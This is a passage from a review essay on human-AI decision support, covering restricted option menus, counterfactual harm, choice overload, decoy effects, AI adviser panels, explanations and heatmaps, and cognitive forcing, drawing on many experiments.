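People picked the right label more often from shorter menus that contained it, except on photos so easy that they were nearly always right. The researchers used this pattern to find the best coverage with fewer answers. They assumed that someone who picks the right label from a menu of five would also have picked it from any shorter version that still contained it, so they could use one answer to evaluate many coverage settings. Nobody can check this assumption directly, because seeing a photo with one menu could affect a person's answer when she sees it again with another. When the researchers scrambled the answers to break the pattern, the setting they found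 was still only 3.8 percent less accurate than the best one.

### Narrowing the choice of actions in a wildfire game

A photo has one right label, but many decisions come in a series where each action changes the situation for the next one. An action's value then depends on what the person does later, so it is hard to say whether a menu contains the right answer. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces coverage with a rule about scores.

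An AI agent scores every possible action by how good an outcome it expects. The system rescales the scores so that the best action gets 1 and the worst gets 0, then permits every action whose score is within ε of the best. The designer sets ε between 0 and 1. For example, if four actions have scores of 1.0, 0.95, 0.7 and 0, and ε is 0.1, the system permits only the first two.

| ε | Lowest score permitted | Permitted actions |
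|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | The best action only |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 and 0.95 |
| 0.35 | 0.65 | 1.0, 0.95 and 0.7 |
| 1 | 0 | All four |

At ε = 0 the AI decides everything, and at ε = 1 the person does. The best value of ε therefore can't give worse average results than the AI or the person alone, as long as the designer finds it and conditions don't change. A lenient menu doesn't guarantee this, because people can always reject the AI's best action.

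The rescaling discards the size of the differences between actions. Suppose the AI expects the four actions to lead to 20, 20.1, 20.6 and 22 more burnt trees. Rescaling these numbers gives the scores in the table. It gives the same scores for 20, 20.01, 20.06 and 20.2, where the choice hardly matters. The system would therefore forbid the same actions in both situations, although in the second it could let the person choose freely with almost no effect on the number of burnt trees.

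The real system also adds a small random amount to the scores of all actions except the best. An action that falls just short of the limit will therefore sometimes get in, and the average result changes gradually as ε changes. This makes it possible to search for the best ε without trying every value:

1. Split the range from 0 to 1 into two halves, and have people play some games at the midpoint of each, 0.25 and 0.75.
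2. Drop any interval whose midpoint did much worse than the best one. Because results change gradually, nearby values are unlikely to be much better.
3. Split the remaining intervals in half and test the new midpoints with more games each, since the differences between them are now smaller.
4. Repeat until the planned number of games runs out, then use the best midpoint.

Straitouri and colleagues tested the system with 1,600 people, who each played ten rounds of a wildfire-fighting game. The forest was a grid of 100 tiles. On each turn, the player put out one burning tile, and the fire could then spread to adjacent healthy tiles, more easily where there were more trees. The score was the number of healthy tiles left at the end. The AI was a Deep Q-Network, a program that learns by trial and error which actions lead to better results, trained on 150,000 simulated games. Players could see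 every burning tile, but the system faded the ones they were not allowed to choose.

Players did best when ε was around 0.1, scoring 29.65 percent better than people playing freely and 2.31 percent better than the AI alone. The score is roughly the number of tiles lost, counted as negative points, so these figures suggest that for every 100 tiles people lost on their own, the AI lost about 72 and people using the menu lost about 70. Nearly all of the improvement came from the AI, and the players' own choices added a little.

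Even that small addition may be an overestimate. The researchers chose the best ε from the same games they used to measure its benefit, and the best of many settings usually scores well partly by luck. But people beat the AI at several values of ε, and the difference near the best value was statistically significant, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole benefit.

The search for ε also worked in a test on the recorded games, but one reported run used 30,000 games, nearly twice as many as people had played, so it must have reused some. A designer starting from scratch might need many participants, who are easier to find for a game than for an emergency department.

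No version of the game faded the poor choices but still allowed them, so the experiment can't show whether players needed the ban. They might have done as well with such a version. Straitouri and colleagues call the game a toy and don't intend to draw conclusions about real emergencies from it.

### One permitted action

*Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people did, as the wildfire study had, and also how they felt about having fewer choices. In the experiment, 274 people watched ten videos of a delivery drone that ran into trouble, such as strong wind or a low battery. After each one, they had seven seconds to choose an action, such as flying higher or landing. Everyone saw six actions, but a simulated AI let them select one, two, four or all six, depending on their group.

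People with one permitted action made better and faster decisions than the other groups. They found the task less demanding than people with four or six options did. However, they felt less autonomous than every other group, and they rated the task as less meaningful than people with two or six options did.

These differences grew over time. On a seven-point scale, people with a choice rated their autonomy 0.2 to 0.5 points higher than people without one after the first video, and 0.6 to 0.9 points higher after the ninth. The gap in meaningfulness grew from at most 0.3 points to between 0.5 and 0.7. The groups did not differ clearly in motivation, but they had used the system for only about ten minutes.

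The gain in performance follows almost directly from the design. In the nine videos that counted towards accuracy, the AI never excluded the right action, so anyone with one option was right if they clicked in time. In the formula, coverage was 100 percent, so the ban never blocked a correct choice. If the AI had excluded the right action in one video out of five, people with one option could not have scored above 80 percent.

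Accuracy did not differ significantly between people with two, four and six options, which seems to conflict with the finding that people choose better from shorter menus of labels. Faas and colleagues built the menus of two and four from the right action and the actions that people had chosen most often in an earlier study. These menus therefore left out mostly wrong answers that few people would have given anyway, which may explain why accuracy did not differ.

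Among people with a choice, those who felt more autonomous also decided more accurately, by about 5 percentage points for each point on the autonomy scale. This doesn't show that autonomy improves decisions. Participants learned after each video whether they had saved the drone, and one of the two autonomy questions was whether they could decide independently how to prevent crashes. People who had just prevented several were probably more likely to say yes.

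### People who would have been right without the menu

A strict menu can raise average accuracy and still make some decisions worse. Suppose a physician working alone correctly diagnoses 75 of 100 patients. With a strict menu, she gets 84 right, because the menu helps her with 12 patients she would have misdiagnosed but omits the right diagnosis for 3 she would have diagnosed correctly on her own.

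Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, call this counterfactual harm. They measure it as the share of cases in which a person would be right unaided but the menu lacks the right answer, which is 3 percent in this example. In their tests with the distorted photos and several image classifiers, every strict menu that removed any options did some harm. They also found a trade-off between accuracy and harm, with the most accurate settings causing harm in more than 1 percent of cases.

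A designer can set a limit on this harm before anyone uses the system, because the calculation needs only past cases that people decided without help. For a given menu setting, the designer counts the past cases in which the person was right and the menu would have excluded the answer. If there are h of these among n cases, the setting is acceptable when

(h + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ the chosen limit

With 199 past cases, a setting may have at most 9 harmful cases if the limit is 5 percent and at most 1 if the limit is 1 percent.

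The method assumes that someone who would be right without the menu would also be right with any menu that contains the answer. The photo researchers made the same assumption and could not check it directly. Straitouri and colleagues also give a version with a weaker assumption that experiments can test, but it gives only a range for the harm, often a wide one.

Like the coverage guarantee, the limit applies only to the average over all cases, so most of the harm could fall on patients with rare diseases. It also gives every error equal weight, even if the rare diseases are the deadliest.

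Lenient advice also harms people in this way, but less reliably. Hedman and colleagues' participants kept nearly half of the right answers that the invented AI contradicted. If the software had accepted only the AI's top diagnosis, they would have lost all of those answers.

### Who answers for an excluded option

A physician who follows a wrong recommendation could have rejected it, but a physician limited to a strict menu couldn't have chosen the right diagnosis if it was missing. Much of the responsibility for those errors should lie with the people who chose the model and the coverage, because they decided that some patients would get menus without the right answer. But the patient's record might show only that the physician chose "heart attack", and not which options she was given.

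The European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which Faas and colleagues take to include autonomous drones. They think it realistic that some overseers will do little more than approve what the AI recommends. Their results also suggest that an organisation could hide this by adding a second option of no practical importance. People with two options felt about as autonomous as people with six, so the extra option might be enough to make an overseer feel in control. The researchers warn against such "pseudo-choices". They also made every drone crash in the tenth video, whatever participants did, so they could ask how responsible people felt, but the paper doesn't report the answers.

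One remedy is to show which options the system has excluded. The drone and wildfire screens did this, but the photo experiment's strict menus listed only the permitted labels. If a physician can see that the software has ruled out a dissection, she can object, and her objection can be recorded.

Another approach is to let people choose an option outside the menu when necessary. Straitouri and colleagues compare strict menus to the automatic systems that stop pilots from taking certain actions, and note that an expert may need to switch such a system off in extreme circumstances. But allowing exceptions makes a strict menu lenient again, and if people use them freely, the advantage of the ban disappears. A hospital could ask physicians to give a short reason for each exception, as Kentucky did with its judges. Asking a second physician to agree would discourage more people, including some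 who are right.

How hard a system should make it to choose an option outside its list depends on how often the people who want to do so are right, compared with how often they would be right if they had to choose from the list. A hospital could find out by first using a version that lets doctors easily enter a diagnosis that isn't listed, and recording each time they do. It could then check those diagnoses once the patients' illnesses became clear.

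## The number, order and source of options

A hospital that has decided whether its physicians may choose an option not on the menu still has to decide how many options to show, in what order, and which ones to put side by side. Two menus with the same best option can lead people to different choices.

### A second drug for hip pain

Redelmeier and Shafir (1995), in *Medical decision making in situations that offer multiple alternatives*, surveyed Canadian family physicians by post, and 287 answered. The physicians read about a patient with hip osteoarthritis and chose whether to start a drug in addition to referring him to a surgeon. When one drug was available, 72 percent prescribed it, but when two similar drugs were available, only 53 percent prescribed either.

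Having a second drug available should not make a physician less likely to prescribe either, because she can still choose the first. Redelmeier and Shafir's explanation is that choosing between two similar drugs is hard, and some physicians avoid the difficulty by starting neither. Psychologists call this preference for the existing course status quo bias. The researchers also gave members of Ontario's parliament a scenario about closing hospitals. More of them voted to keep everything open when they considered two hospitals instead of one, though only 41 members took part. Stanford University News Service's *Common psychological pitfall can skew complex medical decisions* quotes Redelmeier and Shafir as calling the psychological factors "often mild and by no means rampant" in medicine.

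Later studies have not confirmed the effect on physicians. Roswarski, in *Human decision-making in medicine*, gave physicians the osteoarthritis scenario and found no difference between offering one drug and offering two. In a randomised trial with 402 American physicians, Altinger, Maher and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, found the opposite of the 1995 result. In their updated hip scenario, 57.5 percent of physicians added a drug when offered one, and 67.8 percent did when offered two.

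The second scenario resembled a computer alert. A patient with back pain wanted more of an opioid, and the alert suggested anti-inflammatory painkillers instead. When the alert listed one anti-inflammatory, 30.5 percent of physicians gave up the opioid. When it listed two, three or four, the figures were 55, 59 and 55 percent.

Careless answers could explain some of the increase, since someone who clicks at random will pick a new drug more often when more are listed. But random clicking would have raised the share from 67 percent with two painkillers to 80 percent with four, and the actual share stayed flat. Altinger and colleagues also excluded people who rushed or failed attention checks. They suggest that physicians may have sorted the options into painkillers of this kind and everything else, and read the larger group as an implicit recommendation.

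The same hip scenario has given a fall of 19 points, no change and a rise of 10 points. People do tend to favour the option a question describes as the current arrangement. *Revisiting status quo bias* (2021) repeated four classic demonstrations of this tendency and found strong support in three. Whether a second option strengthens it seems to depend on details such as how similar the options are and what the physician already thinks of them.

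### Sixty songs from ChatGPT

Choice overload is the broader claim that too many options make people choose worse, feel less satisfied or not choose at all. Researchers have often treated 24 or 30 options as enough to cause it. Two meta-analyses, from 2010 and 2015, also present the counterargument that a larger range is more likely to include something that suits the person. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Decisions with ChatGPT*, conclude from this literature that overload occurs only under certain conditions.

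They then tested whether it arises with a chatbot. In early 2023 they asked Americans to imagine that ChatGPT had recommended popular songs to them, and showed them a list of 3, 30 or 60. On a seven-point scale, satisfaction rose from 4.74 with 3 songs to 5.17 with 60, and the intention to buy one rose from 3.32 to 3.83. In another of their experiments, people imagined planning a trip to Kyoto:

| Who recommended the places | Number of places | Intention to visit (1 to 7) |
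|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3 / 20 / 70 | 4.84 / 5.05 / 5.28 |
| A friend who knows Kyoto | 3 / 20 / 70 | 5.64 / 5.80 / 5.24 |

Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to a belief that ChatGPT's suggestions are personal and accurate. The gains are small, though, and chance could explain several of them. The friend's short lists also did better than any of ChatGPT's. Among ChatGPT's lists, people rated the longest, with 60 songs, highest, but they also thought it was too long, placing its length at 5.41 on a scale where 4 meant "optimal" and 7 "too many".

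These participants only rated lists of songs. They didn't have to choose a song, and there was no right answer. Ignoring 55 of 60 songs does a listener no harm, but a physician who ignores the right diagnosis makes an error. In the photo-labelling experiments, when the menu contained the right label, people picked it more often from shorter menus.

### What the best number depends on

Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria (2026), in *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search*, built a mathematical model of a shopper and an AI assistant. The shopper describes what she wants, the assistant shows her n products, and she takes the one she likes best. The best arrangement maximises

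value of the chosen product − cost of describing preferences − cost of looking through n products

A shopper saves effort by describing what she wants vaguely, but this gives the assistant less information about her preferences, and showing her more products then makes up for what she left out. The right number of products to show therefore depends on how tiring it is to explain what she wants, how tiring it is to compare products, and how many features matter to her.

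The best number of products, n, grows very quickly with the number of features, d. It is roughly e^(αd), where α is a small number that reflects the costs. With α = 0.15, the formula gives about 9 products for 15 features and about 90 for 30. Dong and colleagues report 15 products for the first case, so the formula is only a rough guide.

In the model, the best policy also depends on how the assistant picks products. If it draws each one at random according to how likely it is to suit the shopper, as a chatbot might by default, the best policy often combines some description with several products. If designers can tune the assistant to give more weight to what the shopper said, the best policy is to rely entirely on describing or entirely on searching, whichever takes less effort.

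The size of the menu in this model depends on how much the person has left unsaid, whereas the size of a conformal set depends on the AI's uncertainty about the answer. The model assumes that the shopper always recognises the best product once she sees it. A physician can't be sure of recognising the right diagnosis, and a patient asking a chatbot about symptoms is even less likely to, so the model's menus would be too long for them. It also assumes that the effort of searching rises with the logarithm of the number of options, so that going from 10 options to 20 adds no more effort than going from 1 to 2. Reading every option carefully would make the longer lists much more tiring than that.

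### First place on the list

People often choose the first item on a ranked list, but this may only mean that the ranking is good. In K Health's online clinic, when clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's ranked list, they took the first entry about 72 percent of the time (60.9 of every 84.2 visits). Three reviewers who had not seen the list chose its first entry in 64 percent of the cases where they agreed with one another. The 8-point gap is a rough estimate of how much being listed first made clinicians more likely to choose a diagnosis, though part of it could come from differences between the reviewed visits and the rest.

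In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, most radiologists gave the first diagnosis on the list even when it was wrong and the correct one was second.

Hiding the ranking removes this attraction but also information. On Cresswell and colleagues' emotion task, people given unranked lists of three options were right less often than the model's first choice, but they couldn't see which option that was.

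Shuffling has a similar drawback. In GPT-4's lists for the radiologists, the first diagnosis was right in 65 percent of cases and one of the five was right in 80 percent. If the lists were shuffled, the first entry would be right in only 16 percent of cases (80 divided by 5). If 30 percent of readers always took the first entry, shuffling would lower overall accuracy by about 15 points, and the other readers' accuracy would have to rise by 21 points to make up for it. Shuffling helps only if it makes most people read the whole list. A trial could test this by giving the same diagnoses to some physicians in ranked order and to others in random order.

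### Options that change the appeal of their neighbours

An option can influence a choice even if nobody picks it. Suppose a physician is comparing two drugs, with invented figures:

| Drug | Patients who get relief | Patients with side effects |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 10% |
| B | 45% | 3% |
| C | 55% | 12% |
| D | 70% | 25% |

Someone choosing between drugs A and B has to weigh relief against side effects, and either choice is reasonable. Drug C is worse than A on both counts but not worse than B on both. Because A is clearly better than C, adding C can make A look better than B too. Marketing researchers call this the decoy effect. Adding drug D, an extreme option, makes A the moderate choice between B and D. People tend to prefer the middle option, which is called the compromise effect.

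A proposer can therefore steer the physician toward A by adding C or D, while describing every drug truthfully. This steering is harder to notice than a single recommendation for A, because the record shows that she saw several options and chose freely.

Redelmeier and Shafir asked 352 neurologists and neurosurgeons which patient should have priority for surgery on a neck artery. Adding another patient made the doctors more likely to favour the most distinctive one, perhaps because the others had become hard to tell apart. Layout alone can also affect choices. In an experiment by Tannenbaum and colleagues, described by Altinger and colleagues, physicians chose aggressive treatments 11 percentage points less often when the screen grouped those treatments on one line and listed the preferred ones separately.

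It is hard to predict which of these effects will be stronger. The list for the man with chest pain might contain a heart attack, unstable angina (a threatened heart attack) and an aortic dissection. The surgery result suggests that a physician who can't decide between the two similar heart conditions might choose the dissection. Altinger and colleagues' painkiller result suggests that listing two heart conditions out of three might make the heart seem the more likely source of the pain. A designer would have to test the actual menu with and without the extra entry to see whether people's preference between the other two changes.

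Redelmeier's simple defence is to name one's second choice and check that the first is better. In the drug example, this means comparing A directly with B, without considering C and D.

### Three AI advisers, or five

Options can also come from several advisers. Tsuchiya and Baba had 260 people predict incomes, reoffending and dating choices with advice from one, three or five AIs. Each AI was a small decision tree that was right 70 percent of the time, and GPT-4o turned the tree's reasons into sentences.

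People predicted incomes correctly in 73.7 percent of cases with three advisers and 70.6 percent with one. The median score for dating choices rose from 64 percent with one adviser to 68 percent with three, but predictions of reoffending did not clearly improve. With five advisers, people did not do clearly better than with one on any task.

If the advisers made their mistakes independently, a majority of three would be right 78 percent of the time and a majority of five 84 percent. But the advisers were decision trees trained on the same 500 cases, so they probably shared many mistakes, and adding more of them would help less than adding independent advisers. The same should hold for chatbots trained on similar text.

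Agreement among the advisers had a large influence. The table shows how often people gave up their first answer when the majority of a panel of three disagreed with it.

| Task | All three agree, rightly | All three agree, wrongly | Two of three agree, rightly | Two of three agree, wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 79% | 46% | 40% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 58% | 31% | 25% |
| Dating | 59% | 68% | 37% | 35% |

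People followed a unanimous panel far more often than a divided one, but they were hardly better at telling whether its advice was right. On two of the tasks, they gave in to unanimous wrong advice at least as often as to unanimous right advice. This comparison is imprecise because panels were seldom both unanimous and wrong. Following a unanimous panel still made sense on average, because it was right more often than the participants were.

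In the panels of five, a single dissenter made people less willing to switch. On the reoffending task, people who disagreed with the majority switched to its answer 67 percent of the time when all five agreed and 38 percent of the time when one dissented. Tsuchiya and Baba recommend showing minority views for this reason. But a dissenter also made people less likely to accept the majority's answer when it was right, which they did in 35 percent of cases rather than 68 percent. When the panel split three to two, the advice did not measurably improve accuracy on any task.

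The study also did not assign dissent at random. The trees probably disagreed most on difficult cases, where people might have hesitated anyway. A cleaner test would show the same case with and without a dissenter.

It is also unclear whether people felt pressure or just counted votes. One participant wrote that the majority "seemed more correct", and another that repeated similar opinions "felt pressuring". Giving the advisers faces, names and a conversational tone made no measurable difference to accuracy or reliance. Tsuchiya and Baba warn that anyone can create an "artificial majority" by copying an AI many times, which would be much harder with human advisers.

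### Second opinions

Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, paired one AI with one other adviser. In their first experiment, 428 online workers judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. For every review, they saw the answer of an AI that was right on 15 of the 20. Some also saw the answer of an earlier worker who had judged the reviews without the AI.

The second opinion made people follow the AI less, whether it was right or wrong. Relative to the spread of the answers, overreliance fell about twice as much as underreliance rose. But the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out and accuracy did not measurably change. People also took longer when the second opinions often disagreed with the AI.

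People trusted the AI less when the second opinion differed from its answer, but they did not trust it more when the two matched. Their trust fell even when the second opinion came from the group of earlier workers who agreed with the AI on only 30 percent of reviews. The AI was right about 15 of the 20 reviews, so workers who agreed with it on only 6 can't have been right about more than 11 on average, which is hardly better than guessing. Participants couldn't know this, because the screen didn't show how accurate the second adviser was.

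A second experiment, with 516 people, labeled the same opinions as coming from either a worker or another AI. The label made no measurable difference. In two of the four groups with second opinions, accuracy was lower than with the AI alone.

In the third experiment, 336 people could ask for a second opinion by clicking a button. Overall, people who had the button again relied less on the AI both when it was wrong and when it was right. Those who used the button at least once followed fewer wrong answers than similar people who had no button, without rejecting more right ones, but only when the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. Lu and colleagues could not randomly assign who would ask for a second opinion, so the people who did may have been more careful to begin with.

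Berger and colleagues analysed a tie-breaking procedure in which a second person's judgement decides the outcome instead of serving as advice. The procedure was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. Lu and colleagues' participants had to weigh the second opinion themselves, and on average it did not help them. The studies used different tasks and people, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a second opinion may help more as a vote than as additional advice.

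## Explanations and confidence figures attached to advice

A second adviser gives people something to check an AI's answer against. More often, designers have the AI itself provide this, as an explanation of its answer or a confidence figure.

Explanations are meant to help people tell right advice from wrong, so an explanation that works should raise acceptance of right advice more than acceptance of wrong advice.

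An explanation can raise overall accuracy without helping people tell right advice from wrong, because accepting more advice of any kind helps if the AI is usually right. In yes-or-no decisions where one in five of the AI's answers is wrong, getting people to accept 10 percentage points more of both its right and its wrong answers raises accuracy by 6 points. Some studies can't show whether explanations help people reject wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, for example, used only cases in which the advice was right, as its researchers acknowledge.

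### Beer reviews, book reviews and law-school questions

Many early studies that found a benefit from explanations used an AI that was more accurate than the people it advised, so those people would have done even better by accepting all of its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, therefore chose cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Online participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was right on 84 percent of the reviews and 65 percent of the questions.

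Everyone who received advice saw the AI's answer and its confidence, which is the probability the model assigned to that answer. Some groups also saw an explanation. For reviews, one display highlighted the words that counted most towards the AI's answer, and another also highlighted the words that counted towards the opposite answer. For the law-school questions, the explanations were short arguments that the researchers took from a preparation book or wrote themselves.

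On the beer reviews, people were right 82 percent of the time alone, 89 percent with the AI's answer and confidence figure, and 88 percent when the display also explained the answer. Adding an explanation did not clearly improve accuracy over the confidence figure alone in any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and law-school questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as would happen if they simply accepted more of its advice. On the book reviews, when the AI was wrong, explaining its answer made people 5 percentage points more accurate than showing the confidence figure alone. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could already spot the AI's mistakes on those reviews.

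They also tried a display that explained both answers only when the AI's confidence was below its median. The AI was wrong on 7 of the 25 beer reviews below the median and on only 1 of the 25 above it. The display made people agree with the AI less when its confidence was low, but their accuracy didn't measurably rise. The AI was right on the other 18 low-confidence reviews, so rejecting more of its answers helps only people who can tell which 7 are wrong.

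Few participants seem to have used explanations to check the AI's reasoning. In a sample of comments from people who saw explanations, about 5 percent mentioned doing so, and 9 percent mentioned using them to read the review faster.

### When checking is cheaper than deciding alone

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people follow wrong advice because checking it isn't worth the effort. In a simplified version of their account, someone checks an answer when

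chance that it is wrong × value of getting it right > effort of checking

An explanation can prevent overreliance by making advice easier to check. It saves little effort when the task is already easy, such as reading a short review. It also fails if it is as hard to follow as the problem itself, as a written argument about a logic question may be. Some researchers think this is why explanations did so little in Bansal and colleagues' experiments.

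They tested the account in five studies with mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI named one, usually with 80 percent accuracy. In some versions, the screen also showed the AI's path to the exit. When the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall, so people could find the error by following the path, without solving the maze. The table shows how often people followed wrong advice.

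| Change to the task | Effect on following wrong advice |
|---|---|
| Traced path added, small or medium maze | No clear change |
| Traced path added, large maze | Fell |
| Path written out in words ("left, up, right") | No clear change from the bare answer |
| Traced path turns blue after it crosses a wall, large maze | Fell to zero, among 15 people |
| 50 cents for each right answer instead of 1 cent, large maze | Fell |

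The account risks explaining too much, since any explanation that failed could be called too hard to check. The last study reduces this risk by measuring how much people valued explanations. Participants chose between solving a maze without an explanation for 100 credits and solving one with an explanation for fewer credits. They would give up about 19 more credits for a traced path than for written directions, and about 17 more for a traced path in a medium maze than in a small one.

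The maze results therefore support the account, but a traced path is an unusually good explanation. It is close to a proof, because an exit is right if the line reaches it without crossing a wall. The simulated AI also showed its mistake whenever it was wrong, whereas a real model can give plausible reasons for a wrong answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that some common explanations give only a rough idea of what influenced a model and may not show whether its answer is true.

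The account suggests that explanations should help most when an answer is hard to find but easy to verify. For example, if an AI marked where on a scan it detected a tear in the aorta, a physician could look there. The step-by-step reasoning that helped radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study may also have made checking easier, although GPT-4's diagnoses were better in that version.

### Heatmaps on chest X-rays

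A heatmap shows the user where to look by colouring the parts of an image that most influenced a model. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested heatmaps in a trial summarised in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024) on PSNet, the US government's patient-safety site. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital physicians, 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 states took part between April 2022 and January 2023. They assessed whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or a chronic lung disease. About half saw the AI's ratings alone, and the others also saw a heatmap on the chest X-ray.

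In one trial, clinicians were right 73 percent of the time without AI, MDedge reports. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without explanatory heatmaps and 4.4 with them, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Models that the researchers had made systematically biased lowered clinicians' accuracy, and Healthcare Dive reports that the heatmaps did not significantly help. The small extra gain from heatmaps with the accurate model may therefore mean only that clinicians accepted more of its advice.

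A heatmap shows which area of an image influenced a model's prediction, but not what the model inferred from that area. A coloured patch at the base of the lung could fit either pneumonia or heart failure, so the clinician still has to read the X-ray. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 percent when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5 percent when they also saw an image explanation. The second increase could be due to chance.

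### Four kinds of support for visual puzzles

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared several kinds of support using puzzles in which people choose the missing panel of a pattern from eight options. In a first study, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy was 37.0 percent alone, 49.8 percent after the answer and 48.8 percent after the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer but rose when they saw the explanation, even though the explanation did not make them more accurate.

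In the second study, 100 students each attempted ten hard puzzles in one of five conditions. One group had no advice. The others saw the AI's answer, either alone or with a written explanation, a heatmap, or the model's probabilities for all eight options. The AI was right on six of the ten puzzles. Accuracy was 24.6 percent without advice and between 53.5 and 60.5 percent in the four groups with advice, which did not differ significantly from one another.

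Cohen and colleagues ran a third study with 80 students, using law-school questions and again an AI that was right in 60 percent of cases. The table gives the results that can be compared between the two tasks. The overall accuracy in the first row follows from the other two figures.

| Task and display | Followed right advice | Replaced wrong advice with the right answer | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
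| Puzzles, written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles, probabilities for all options | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Law-school questions, answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Law-school questions, explanation by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Law-school questions, explanation by people | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Law-school questions, probabilities for all options | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

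On the puzzles, people with probabilities corrected errors in 30 of 80 answers, compared with 13 of 80 for people with written explanations. Each group's 80 answers came from 20 people, and the researchers had not calculated beforehand how many participants they needed. The test across all four groups narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.055). The groups also differed in more than the display. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model, wrote the explanations, while the heatmaps and probabilities came from DCNet, a network trained on such puzzles. The researchers also selected the ten puzzles separately for each condition.

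ChatGPT-5's explanations on the law-school questions are the clearest success in these experiments. People followed more right advice, corrected more wrong advice, and were more accurate than the AI alone. The groups were again small, though, and the paper reports the same test statistic for error correction and for accuracy, so one of the two may be a copying error. ChatGPT-5 had commented on each of the four possible answers, which may have given people an argument for the right one when its own choice was wrong. Human-written explanations, taken from Bansal and colleagues' experiment, helped much less, so a written argument doesn't always make checking easier.

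### Judges and changes that never happened

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the case that would have changed the advice. In a bail case, it might show that the Public Safety Assessment would have recommended lighter conditions if the defendant had missed one fewer hearing. Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022), in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, hoped these explanations would show judges how sensitive the tool is to small changes like this. If one old missed hearing accounts for a strict recommendation, a judge could ask why the defendant missed it.

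Researchers interviewed eight sitting judges in two states where courts already used the assessment. The judges thought aloud as they decided on invented defendants, first with the recommendation alone and then with a list of every single change to the defendant's details that would have altered it. At first the judges took these changes as new facts about the defendant. One wanted to know what the pending charge was, although there was none. Some were confused because the screen listed changes that would make the recommendation stricter next to others that would make it more lenient.

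When the researchers explained that the changes were hypothetical, the judges generally ignored them and kept their decisions. The last four judges received a fuller presentation on how to use the explanations, and nearly all of them could explain the idea correctly, but they behaved the same way. Only one judge described a case in which the explanations might matter: this judge would question the tool if a single factor moved the recommendation by several steps.

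Judges who understood the explanations still saw no use for them, so the effort of checking doesn't explain this result well. They saw their job as deciding about the person, while the explanations were about the tool. Yacoby and colleagues suggest that legal training adds to the problem, because lawyers learn to ask what would have happened if someone had acted differently, but not what a tool would have calculated for someone with a different past. The eight judges were very consistent, but they are too few to show how common this reaction is.

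### Are probabilities for every option a menu?

A display that gives a probability for every possible answer is an option menu, because it shows more than one candidate, and its coverage is 100 percent. But the puzzles and law-school questions already listed every answer, so the display added only the probabilities.

Whether people treat such a display as a menu probably depends on how the model spreads its probability. Figures of 30 and 27 percent for the top two options give the reader a reason to compare them, while figures of 96 and 2 percent work like a single recommendation. On the puzzles, DCNet often spread its probability over several options. On the law-school questions, ChatGPT-5 often gave its answer a very high figure even when the answer was wrong, and people who saw its probabilities did no better than people who saw only the answer. Neither model's figures had been calibrated,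 that is, adjusted so that answers with a figure of 80 percent would be right about 80 percent of the time.

People may also make poor use of the figures. Cohen and colleagues applied a simple rule to the puzzle answers of the 20 people who saw probabilities. The rule took the AI's answer if the highest probability was more than 10 percentage points above the second, and otherwise kept the person's. This would have raised accuracy from 60.5 to 69.5 percent. Over the 200 answers, the rule gained about 23 by accepting right AI answers that people had rejected, and lost about 5 where people had corrected the AI. The researchers set the 10-point limit before they looked at people's performance, but tested the rule on only ten puzzles.

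## Judging before seeing the advice, or without a recommendation

Explanations help only people who read them, and Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue in *To Trust or to Think* that people rarely study each one. Instead, people form a general opinion of how competent the AI is. The paper borrows a remedy from medicine, where many diagnostic errors come from poor reasoning rather than missing knowledge. A doctor can work through a checklist, pause before settling on a diagnosis, or explicitly rule out an alternative. Researchers call such designs cognitive forcing because they make people do some of their own thinking before they can accept an answer.

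Vasconcelos and colleagues attribute overreliance to the effort of checking advice, and they see cognitive forcing as changing how much effort people save by accepting it. Someone who accepts advice at once avoids the work of thinking about the case, but if she has to think about it anyway, accepting the advice saves her much less.

### Three ways to hold back advice

Buçinca and colleagues showed online workers pictures of meals and asked them to swap the ingredient with the most carbohydrates for one that had few carbohydrates and a similar flavour. The workers picked each ingredient from a list of about ten, so random guessing would get both right about 1 percent of the time. A simulated AI named the ingredient to remove and four possible replacements, and gave estimates of the carbohydrates each replacement would save and how similar its flavour was. For a quarter of the meals, the AI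 wrongly named an ingredient with few carbohydrates as the one to remove.

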